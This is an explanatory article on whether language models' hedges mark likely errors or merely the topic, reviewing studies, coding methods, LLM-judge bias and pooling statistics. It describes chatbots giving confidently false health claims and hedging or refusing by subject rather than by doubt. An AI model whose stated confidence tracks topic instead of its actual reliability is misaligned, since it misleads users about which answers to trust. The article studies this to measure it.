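# Measuring whether language models' hedges track likely error or only the topic

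## What a hedge says and what it might be responding to

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often soften their answers with a "might" or an "I think", and may add a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. Linguists use the term "hedge" for a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers on how models put uncertainty into words. None was older than 2022, and most covered only uncertainty expressed as numbers. A narrower question is whether a model hedges the answers most likely to be wrong, or hedges on whole subjects, such as medicine, however good the answer is.

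Suppose two people ask the same chatbot about medicines. One takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and asks whether grapefruit juice matters. The chatbot replies that the juice raises the amount of the drug in the blood, "but I can't be certain". The other is allergic to penicillin and asks about amoxicillin. The chatbot replies that amoxicillin is a safe alternative, "but I can't be certain". The first answer is right, but the second is dangerously wrong because amoxicillin is a penicillin. Since both answers carry the same hedge, a reader who didn't know the pharmacology could not use it to tell which one was wrong.

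Two answers are too few to prove anything about the chatbot. A speaker who says "I can't be certain" and is right seven times in ten is using the phrase honestly, even though most of the hedged answers are right. A tally over many answers would count against the chatbot if the phrase appeared as often on the right ones as on the wrong ones.

### Which cautious phrases concern the claim

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea of a hedge to George Lakoff's 1973 work, which treated category membership as a matter of degree and hedges as words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Strengthening markers, such as "certainly" or "I am sure that", signal greater confidence. Hedges and strengthening markers are usually called epistemic markers, meaning phrases that signal how sure the speaker is that a claim is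 true. "There is an 80% chance" expresses this with a number. Researchers use the term verbalized confidence when a model states its confidence in words or figures, usually because someone asked.

These hedges have no fixed value. In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers for lower and upper bounds on the confidence behind various phrases, and the bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average. Percentages look more precise, but speakers round them, and listeners often take "65%" as an approximation.

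A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" describes the speaker's standing, and it is equally true whether the answer is right or wrong. A referral such as "see a doctor" is advice about what to do next. It may accompany doubt, but it can also be the confident and correct answer, as when someone describes crushing chest pain.

Studies do not always distinguish between these. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about common health problems and recorded whether each reply had a disclaimer. They counted both "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" and "Please consult a healthcare provider" as disclaimers. One reply included the false claim "Heartburn is never dangerous", followed by a statement that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. Anyone who counted that disclaimer as a hedge would score the reply as cautious, even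 though it made the claim about heartburn with complete confidence.

Abstentions, where the model declines to answer, are harder to classify. For the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the researchers asked a model for wordings that ranged from high confidence to "complete uncertainty, reject to reply", which makes declining the lowest level of confidence. That fits a model that lacks the answer but not one that declines because its developer restricted medical advice, and a user often cannot tell which has happened. In both cases, the model makes no claim that can be marked right or wrong.

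### Four patterns

A model's hedges track error if, within a single topic, it hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. They track only the topic if the model hedges more on some topics than others but, within each topic, hedges right and wrong answers equally often. Hedges could also track both, or neither. The invented figures below give the share of answers hedged under each pattern.

| Pattern | Medicine, right answers | Medicine, wrong answers | Geography, right answers | Geography, wrong answers |
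|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error tracking | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Topic tracking | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 50% | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A model may hedge more in medicine than in geography only because it makes more errors in medicine. Suppose it hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, whatever the topic. If it gets 40% of medical questions and 10% of geography questions wrong, it will hedge 36% of its medical answers and 24% of its geography answers. Distinguishing this from a reaction to the subject requires hedging rates for right and wrong answers within each topic.

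Hedges that track only the topic still carry some information. Suppose the error rates stay the same and the model answers 100 questions in each subject, hedging as in the topic-tracking row of the table. It hedges 70 answers, of which 25 (36%) are wrong, and leaves 130 unhedged, of which 25 (19%) are wrong. Somebody who saw only the hedges, and not the questions, would be right to trust the hedged answers less. But readers do see the questions, and 40% of the medical answers are wrong whether or not they are hedged, so a reader learns nothing about a particular medical answer from its hedge. At best, the reader learns that the model is unreliable on medicine, which a single notice at the top of the page could have conveyed. If the model were in fact better at medicine than at geography, the same hedges would mislead readers about which subject to distrust.

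Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested how subject-wide notices of that sort affect people. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models, some about AI in general and some about health. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, and the health-specific versions lowered it further. They did not make people more confident about when to rely on the AI. The study measured only people's confidence in their judgment, not how good that judgment was. Still, the result is what one would expect if a broad warning shifts overall trust but gives people little help in telling one case from another.

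### Caution without doubt

People hedge for many reasons besides being unsure. Ulmer and colleagues collect several from linguistics and psychology. Speakers hedge to be polite, and more so with a manager, a teacher or a parent than with an equal. They hedge more when being wrong could have serious consequences, such as a bad financial decision. They also hedge to limit what others can hold them to, since a confident speaker loses credibility after a mistake.

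Listeners partly allow for this. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. Presumably they assumed that a speaker giving worse news had chosen the word partly out of tact.

A physician who writes "this may be malignant" might be unsure, or kind, or careful about liability. Language models learn from text that people wrote under these pressures, and Ulmer and colleagues found that the frequency of epistemic markers in such text depends heavily on its domain. Later training towards answers that developers prefer can add other habits. A model could therefore hedge about medicine because cautious writing is the norm there, regardless of whether a given answer is likely to be wrong. It could also hedge because it is in some sense unsure, and readers cannot tell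 which from the wording alone.

### What readers do with a hedge

The distinction would matter little if readers ignored hedges or took them as politeness. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on how people respond to hedges. The researchers wrote the hedges themselves, so the study doesn't show how a model hedges.

The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Kim and colleagues had taken these answers, with small edits, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One of the three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first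 person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedged half was chosen at random, so a hedge was no more likely on a wrong answer than on a right one.

| Group | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
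| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Readers who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered more accurately than readers who saw no hedges, and both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges changed agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Within the first-person group, people reported using the AI's answer 73% of the time when it had no hedge and 57% when it had one, and they reported doing more internet searches of their own when the answer was hedged.

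The hedges were placed at random, so they cannot have made people more accurate by pointing to the errors. The likelier explanation is that the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right on about three questions in four, so almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. The results within the first-person group fit this explanation. Its members were correct on 75.7% of the hedged answers and 73.6% of the unhedged ones, a difference that was not significant, and both figures are well above the 63.9% of the group that saw no hedges. (The estimates come from separately fitted statistical models, so the comparison is a loose one.) The hedges seem to have worked in part as a general warning about the system. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites the experiment as finding no gain in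 accuracy, which is fair for the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers but not for the one between groups.

The effect of hedging on readers' accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues split the results by whether the AI's answer was correct. When it was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered that share from 94.8% to 83.1%. If readers kept reacting this way, hedges placed at random would do net harm once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. First-person hedges had smaller effects, lowering the share from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raising it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong, which puts their break-even point at about 74%. These figures are rough, and people would probably treat a more reliable system differently,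 but the placement of hedges should still matter more as models become more accurate.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 attributed them to the system's inability to answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only a few mentioned liability or a rule against giving medical advice. Most of these readers therefore took the hedges to track likely error. If a model's hedges follow the topic instead, they do not support that conclusion.

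Kim and colleagues' experiment is limited evidence on its own. Its participants were American crowdworkers answering set questions in September 2023, not people worried about their own symptoms, and people have since had three more years of chatbots. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is close to a replication in design, with 192 people, the same kind of medical questions and many of the same measures. But it replaced the verbal hedges with scores and colored highlights based on the confidence of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old by 2026. None of these displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66% in every group, and highlighting uncertain words even raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. So the gain that Kim and colleagues found does not carry over to every way of showing doubt, but the later study did not test whether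 it would recur with the original wording.

People may also not notice the wording at all. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident each chatbot reply sounded on a seven-point scale. The scores for accurate replies average 5.4 for those written in a confident tone and 5.3 for those written tentatively. For inaccurate replies, the averages are 4.0 and 4.1 respectively. The ratings seem to have depended on the content and hardly on the tone, although the survey was small, an AI tool generated the replies, and nobody checked beforehand that the tentative ones sounded tentative.

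Poelitz and colleagues come closest to testing how much well-placed hedges help, though they used a puzzle rather than medical questions. Their 210 participants judged recorded moves by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model well behind those of December 2026. In each move, the model had tried to pick the puzzle piece that a human partner described, and only 36% of the moves were right. When people saw a precise description of the chosen piece and no hedge, they accepted 57% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones. When the researchers used their knowledge of the correct piece to add hedges only to wrong moves, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while acceptance of right moves barely changed, at 74%. Another group saw the same hedges on moves where the model's own stated beliefs were most spread out. Of those hedged moves, 69% were wrong, only slightly more than the 64% of all moves that were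 wrong. This group accepted 50% of the wrong moves and only 60% of the right ones. When a right move had a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

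## How studies count hedges and mark answers

To find out whether a model hedges its wrong answers more than its right ones, researchers have to label each answer as hedged or not and as correct or not. They therefore have to decide how to ask the question, what counts as a hedge, how strong each hedge is, how to mark the answer, and what to do when the model doesn't give one. Some of these choices can make hedges look informative when they aren't, or hide a real link between hedging and error.

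### Asking the question

The prompt's instructions and length limits affect what kind of hedge a study can observe. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) told five models only to answer "accurately and concisely", so any hedges in the replies were unprompted. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) instructed 13 models to convey their uncertainty by hedging, with at most one epistemic marker per sentence. That suits a study of what each phrase means when a model uses it, but it can't show how often models hedge unprompted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Linwei Tao and colleagues) asked for answers of no more than one sentence, which leaves little room for a disclaimer.

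Multiple-choice tests produce no hedges if the model replies with only a letter. Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, removed the options from 1,365 questions about MRI scanning, so models had to answer in their own words. Accuracy fell from 95–97% to 58–61% for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since superseded. Moving to free text therefore changes how many wrong answers a model could hedge.

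The answers to some of these questions depended on the make of scanner, and 1.7% of replies contained a hedge because the question didn't name it. When Radau added a sentence naming the scanner, that share fell to 0.07%. Such hedges reflect missing information in the question, so they are weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer.

### Five ways to code a hedge

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about combining two drugs, and it replies, "You may take ibuprofen with amoxicillin, as the two generally don't interact. Please consult your doctor." The advice is correct for most people. Five coding methods would treat this reply differently.

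| Method | What decides the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | "May" is on the list | Hedged |
| Human raters, three levels | "Generally" belongs to the middle level | Qualified, so not hedged |
| Extraction by a language model | "Generally" weakens the claim, while "may" gives permission | One marker, "generally" |
| Trained mapper | The tone of the wording | A number, perhaps 70 to 90 out of 100 |
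| Clinical rubric | The only caution is generic advice to see a doctor | 2 out of 5 |

The entries for extraction and the mapper are what the published instructions and examples suggest, not output from the tools.

In phrase matching, a program searches each reply for a fixed list of words. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has 12 entries, among them "might", "may", "perhaps", "likely" and any form of "seem". The program skips a match if a negation such as "not" or "never" comes within the three words before it. The search takes little computing power, and anyone who reruns it gets the same count. But it counts "may" even when the word gives permission rather than expressing doubt, and the list leaves out "I think" and "I'm not sure". It would also miss "I can't be certain", the hedge in the earlier example about grapefruit juice and penicillin.

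The researchers chose those words to suit explanations of moral judgments, and lists made for one field often work poorly in another. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) searched 276,778 chest X-ray reports for 35 terms and found 155,542 hedges. Four phrases, "consistent with", "concerning for", "compatible with" and "suggestive of", made up 22.3% of them. None of the four is on the moral-judgment list, so that list would have missed more than a fifth of the radiologists' hedges.

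Human raters can consider context, but their results depend on the categories they use. Sadi and colleagues used three levels. "Hedged" covers wording such as "I think" and "might", and "assertive" covers words such as "definitely". The middle level, "qualified", covers "likely" and "generally" but is also the default for plain statements, so "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is likely Canberra" get the same code. An answer that Sadi and colleagues report as unhedged may therefore still contain a weak hedge, as they acknowledge.

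A language model can extract hedges without a fixed list. Liu and Cohan split each reply into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, pick out the epistemic markers and merge near-identical ones. Sentences without a marker got the label "no hedge". They checked the model's output against their own annotations of 300 samples. 97% of the markers it extracted were genuine (precision 0.97), and it missed none (recall 1.0).

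That is a strong result, though the models had been told to hedge, which probably made the hedges easier to spot. Liu and Cohan also discarded sentences with more than one marker, which would exclude a sentence such as "I'm not sure, but it might be 1912." The model may be least certain in the most heavily hedged sentences.

Researchers who extract hedges must still decide what the doubt is about. For *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract phrases that expressed doubt about a particular finding, but it sometimes returned words about the finding's severity or onset instead. The researchers also removed "difficult to assess" in 11 cases because they took it to describe a poor view rather than uncertainty, though a poor view is arguably a good reason to be uncertain.

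A trained mapper gives a whole sentence a number for how confident it sounds, without using a list of phrases. To build theirs, Tao and colleagues had four models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. They sampled 10,000 of the sentences and had five crowdworkers rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100. They then averaged the ratings for each level, using only workers who had followed the instructions carefully, and discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. The 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings became the test set.

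The mapper is a small language model that Tao and colleagues trained on ratings of other sentences from the same survey. Its mean squared error on the test set was about 51, or a typical miss of about 7 points. Larger models, including GPT-5, had mean squared errors of 183 to 385 when prompted to score the same sentences, or typical misses of about 14 to 20 points.

This comparison favors the mapper, which had learned from the same crowd's ratings, while the prompted models had not. The screening also removed three quarters of the ratings, including much of the disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues note that a rating of 30% or 70% would be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple". The 7-point error is measured against the average of the ratings that remained, and an individual reader may interpret a hedge quite differently. The training sentences were short answers to trivia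 questions, so it isn't clear how well the mapper would handle a long medical reply.

There is some evidence that longer texts are harder to score. Liu and Cohan prompted eight models to rate the decisiveness of 800 texts of varying length that people had already rated. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached a correlation of 0.68 with the average human rating. Its scores were much closer to human ratings on sentences containing a single stock phrase. For example, it gave sentences with "likely" an average score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a human median of 0.70.

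### Generic and specific doubt

None of these four methods distinguishes a hedge that could go on any medical answer from one that fits the case. Clinical rubrics, which give a rater a description of each score, can. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, define five scores for how well a reply expresses uncertainty:

| Score | Description |
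|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds certain although the case is ambiguous |
| 2 | Hedges generically, as in "please consult a doctor" |
| 3 | Names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what is uncertain or missing |
| 5 | Also sorts conclusions into established, probable, possible and unresolved, and explains what could reduce the doubt |

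The invented reply about ibuprofen gets a 2 for its generic referral, although a rater who saw nothing to be unsure about could argue for a 4. If the reply had ended with "unless you have kidney disease, which you haven't mentioned", it would get at least a 3 for naming a specific gap. Phrase matching would not count this addition, because it contains no word on the list.

To judge whether a hedge is specific, a rater has to know what there is to be unsure about. *ClinAlign* (2026) helps by defining three kinds of health question: those that contain enough information, those that lack details the user could supply, and those that only an examination or a test could settle. A follow-up question makes sense when details are missing, and a referral makes sense when the patient needs an examination.

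Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters agree on these scores. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) suggests that raters may disagree most about questions with missing details, where a specific hedge would be especially useful. In HealthBench, an OpenAI test, a language model marks chatbot replies to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. To check the model's marking, physicians judged a subset of the replies. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question was missing details that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain.

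The rubric also requires a rater to know how uncertain the case is before scoring the wording, so knowledge of the right answer can influence the hedge score. Any link between that score and errors would then come partly from the scoring method. Coders who use the other methods can work from the wording alone.

### When raters agree on the wrong label

The coding in Sadi and colleagues' study shows how much can go wrong even in a careful project. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?". Two of the researchers each coded about half the replies, and both coded a shared sample to check their agreement.

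The raters' agreement on hedging, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.498 at first. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The raters reread their definitions and scored the hedges again, and kappa rose to 1.0 across 359 replies. This jump from moderate to perfect agreement suggests that they had settled on a simple rule. It doesn't show that the rule was good, and they kept no record of how they resolved their differences.

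The two raters agreed well on correctness (kappa = 0.853), yet many of their labels were wrong. When a model replied "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" and asked for more context, the rubric called for an abstention, but the raters usually marked such replies as incorrect. In the shared sample, both raters marked all 19 of these replies as incorrect, so the error did not lower the agreement score.

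Sadi and colleagues found the problem by comparing the labels with the rubric before their analysis. With help from an AI model, they reviewed 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language and recoded 247 as abstentions. The final data contain 251 abstentions, and the other four are replies that a model never finished. The raters had evidently missed every completed reply that should have been labeled an abstention.

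Mistakes like this can make hedges look far more informative about error than they are, because many requests for clarification open with "I'm not sure". In the corrected data, the models hedged about 25% of their wrong answers. That figure would have been about 49% if the 247 replies had stayed in the data as wrong answers and the raters had coded all of them as hedged. Sadi and colleagues published the original label of every recoded reply so that others can check their decisions.

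### Marking the answer

Language models now mark most free-text answers, usually by comparing them with a reference answer. Radau used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and checked its marks on 136 answers against a human marker's. The marks matched on 122 answers, and Grok's were too strict on 13 of the other 14.

If a strict marker rejects some right answers, whether or not they are hedged, the model's hedges will seem to track errors less closely than they do. Suppose a model hedges 60 of 100 wrong answers and 20 of 100 right ones, and the marker wrongly rejects 20 right answers at random. About four of those will be hedged, so the study will report hedges on 64 of 120 "wrong" answers, or 53%. The rate on right answers stays at 20%, so the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 33.

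Language models used as markers can reject correct answers because they are hedged. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, took answers that people had already marked and added hedges without changing the content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form but only 73.7% with hedges. For Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, the share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Human markers were about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain ones (87.3%).

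GPT-4o's marks on that set would make a model's hedges seem to track error even if they didn't. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it hedges 30% of both right and wrong answers. If GPT-4o accepted and rejected these answers at the same rates as on that set, hedges would appear in about 36% of the answers marked wrong and 25% of those marked right. These markers are several generations old, and GPT-4 Turbo showed no such bias on the same answers, so the problem may not affect current markers. Researchers can easily test for it by adding hedges to answers whose marks are already known.

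Clear instructions to the marker may also help. Tao and colleagues told their marker to accept a hedged answer if it contained the right information and nothing that contradicted it. Liu and Cohan asked their marker only whether the reply contained text equivalent to the reference answer, and its marks matched people's on 99% of 300 samples.

Older automatic marking can distort results even more. One common measure, ROUGE, counts how many words an answer shares with the reference, so some versions of it lower the score of a hedged answer because the hedge adds words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language model that agreed better with human markers, then retested methods for detecting wrong answers. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC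 of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the new marking, the AUROC of one method based on token probabilities fell by as much as 45.9%. The paper did not test hedges, but any study of hedges that relies on word overlap is open to the same problem.

### When the model gives no answer

Studies treat abstentions in incompatible ways. Sadi and colleagues leave them out of their error rates. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of questions about drugs, uses a model to label replies as "Uncertain" or "Confident", and requests for clarification count as uncertain. Tao and colleagues give abstentions a confidence of zero when they calculate AUROC, but drop them when they measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

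Counting "I don't know" as zero confidence can raise a model's AUROC even if the model never hedges an answer. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, all in the same tone, and responds "I don't know" to 20 more. Among the 80 answers, the AUROC is 0.5. Counting the 20 abstentions as wrong answers with zero confidence raises it to 0.67. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward a model for declining questions it can't answer, but it doesn't measure whether the hedges in the answers people receive are useful.

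Scoring refusals as 0 is also a convention. Tao and colleagues told their crowdworkers to do so, and some gave refusals 100 instead. The researchers treated those scores as failures to follow instructions, but one of the scoring prompts from earlier work that they tested for comparison also gives refusals the maximum score. Only 11 of their 1,622 test sentences expressed complete uncertainty. If people rated all 11 at 0 and the prompt gave them 100, those sentences alone would add about 68 to the prompt's mean squared error, which was 278 with GPT-5 and 385 with GPT-5 mini.

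Whether a vague answer counts as an answer depends on the marking instructions. Tao and colleagues' marker treats "around 100k" as not attempted when the correct figure is 120k, although a reader would probably take it as an answer. Sadi and colleagues leave out abstentions so that their hedging rates cover only actual answers, but this can make a model that declines the hardest questions look better than it is. They therefore also report the share of questions each model answered, which was 98.3% for complete questions and 66.3% for those with a detail removed.

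## How to tell error tracking from topic tracking

Once each answer is labeled as hedged or unhedged and as right or wrong, the results fit in a table with four cells. Suppose a model answers 1,000 trivia questions and gets half wrong. It hedges 125 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 125 | 25 |
| Not hedged | 375 | 475 |

The hedging rate is 25% on wrong answers and 5% on right ones. Researchers can summarize a table of such results with several statistics, but each leaves something out. All of these statistics can also mislead if researchers add up the tables for different topics before calculating them.

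### Statistics for a single topic

For a yes/no hedge, AUROC reduces to simple arithmetic. Let *w* be the hedging rate on wrong answers and *r* the rate on right ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one sounds less sure when it has a hedge and the right one doesn't, which has probability *w*(1 − *r*). The two tie when both have a hedge or neither does, which has probability *wr* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*). Ties count half, so adding the first probability to half of the second gives:

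AUROC = 0.5 + (*w* − *r*)/2

In the trivia example the gap is 20 percentage points, so the AUROC is 0.60.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the same result for medical tests and shows how much the half credit for ties can change the score. Two commands in the statistics program Stata returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same small table because only one of them gave that credit. Without it, the formula is *w*(1 − *r*), and a hedge that is equally common on right and wrong answers scores at most 0.25, instead of the 0.5 that would normally indicate chance.

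AUROC depends only on the gap between the two rates, so very different hedges can share a value. A model that hedges 80% of its wrong medical answers and 60% of its right ones also scores 0.60, but its hedges are much weaker evidence of error. The likelihood ratio, *w*/*r*, shows the difference, at 5 for trivia and 1.33 for medicine. Multiplying the odds of an error by this ratio gives the odds after a hedge. For trivia, the odds go from even to 5 to 1, so 83% of the hedged answers are wrong. If 10% of the medical answers are wrong, the odds go from 1 to 9 to only 1.33 to 9, so 13% of the hedged answers are wrong.

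The likelihood ratio of a hedge applies only to hedged answers. In the trivia example, 44% of the unhedged answers are wrong, so the absence of a hedge gives little assurance that an answer is correct.

Yule's Y measures the association between two yes/no properties. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, its standard form is:

Y = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*))

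Y runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. It is 0.43 for the trivia answers and 0.24 for the medical ones. These values do not translate directly into a chance of error. Y is also 1 whenever *b* or *c* is zero, however few hedges there are.

Ulmer and colleagues used Y to compare hedges with strengthening markers, so their calculation leaves out answers with neither. The formula in their paper multiplies the two hedge counts together and the two strengthener counts together, which would measure which kind of marker is more common. Their explanation of Y's values fits the standard formula, so the one in the paper is probably a misprint.

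Expected calibration error, or ECE, requires a number for each answer's confidence. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

To compute ECE for hedges, someone has to decide what confidence a hedge expresses. Suppose researchers count a hedged trivia answer as 50% confident and a plain one as 90%. In fact, 17% of the hedged answers and 56% of the plain ones are correct, so the ECE is 0.34. If the researchers had used 17% and 56% instead, the ECE would have been zero, even though the model hedged the same answers and the AUROC was still 0.60. A poor ECE may therefore reflect how researchers convert hedges to numbers, or how readers interpret them, as much as where the model puts its hedges.

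A model can also have a low ECE without being able to pick out its errors. If it gave 50% confidence to every trivia answer and half of them were right, it would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) report a similar case in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model that has since been superseded, how likely its answers were to be correct. Rescaling the replies cut the ECE from 0.25 to 0.007 but made the model no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

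### The limit set by rare hedges

If a model hedges 2% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, every hedge marks an error. The AUROC is still only 0.51, because in 98% of comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one, neither is hedged and they tie. If a model hedges a share *w* of its wrong answers, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + *w*/2.

| | Trivia | Medicine | Rare hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
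| Wrong answers hedged | 25% | 80% | 2% |
| Right answers hedged | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 1.33 | Infinite |
| Yule's Y | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1 |

An AUROC near 0.5 can thus mean that the model hedges in the wrong places, rarely hedges, or hedges almost everything. For example, a model that hedges all of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones also scores 0.51. Readers need the separate hedging rates for wrong and right answers to distinguish these cases, so a study should not publish only an AUROC.

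A yes/no hedge has a single threshold, so a more suspicious reader can't adjust it to catch more errors. With a percentage, that reader could check everything below 90% instead of everything below 70%. Muschelli points out that the straight lines in a plot of a yes/no test suggest a range of settings that nobody can choose.

### Pooling can create a signal

Suppose the model in the earlier example of topic tracking answers 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 everyday questions, which replace the geography questions. It gets 40% of the medical questions and 10% of the everyday ones wrong. Within each topic, it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is 60% for medical answers and 10% for everyday ones.

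| | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 240 of 400 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Everyday | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 250 of 500 (50%) | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 0.60 |

The hedges carry no information about error within either topic, but the pooled data give an AUROC of 0.60, a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and a Y of 0.21. A reader couldn't tell from these pooled figures that the hedges track only the topic.

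The reason is that AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, including answers on different topics. Of the 750,000 such pairs here, 420,000 cross topics, and in 360,000 of those the wrong answer is medical and the right one is everyday. The medical answer is more likely to contain a hedge, so these pairs mostly raise the model's AUROC.

Calibration scores can mislead in the same way. In the pooled data, 64% of the hedged answers and 81% of the unhedged ones are right. If researchers assign those percentages as the confidence levels, the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the ECE within each topic is 0.11.

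Ghinassi and colleagues found pooling effects of this kind in their own results. Their test had four parts, with questions about sounds, images or both, and the share of correct answers ranged from about 40% in one part to over 80% in another. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small open model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.698 when they pooled the parts and 0.656 when they averaged the four separate values. The choice also changed which method scored higher. A method based on the model's written reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.650, well below stated confidence, but an average of 0.660, slightly above it. The stated confidences were percentages the model gave on request, not hedges, but pooling can affect the AUROC of hedges in the same way.

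### Pooling can hide a signal

The error can also go in the opposite direction. For example, we can add 1,000 medical answers from the same model, 10% of them wrong, to the trivia answers from the start of this section.

| | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Trivia | 125 of 500 (25%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 0.60 |
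| Both together | 205 of 600 (34%) | 565 of 1,400 (40%) | 0.47 |

The model's hedges are useful in both topics, since within each it hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. The pooled result is still worse than chance because the model is much more cautious about medicine, the topic it knows better. More than half of all the pairs compare a wrong trivia answer with a right medical one, and the model hedges 25% of wrong trivia answers and 60% of right medical ones. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the hedges are slightly misleading.

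This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The problem is well known in medical testing. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) considers tests whose results vary with a factor such as the patient's age. If age is also related to the disease, pooling all ages can make the test look better or worse than it is at any given age.

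### Splitting the association into two parts

Error tracking and topic tracking can be separated exactly. Each answer gets two scores. *H* is 1 if the answer has a hedge and 0 otherwise, and *E* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The covariance of *H* and *E* is the share of answers that are both hedged and wrong, minus the product of the share hedged and the share wrong. It is zero when hedges fall on errors exactly as often as they would by chance.

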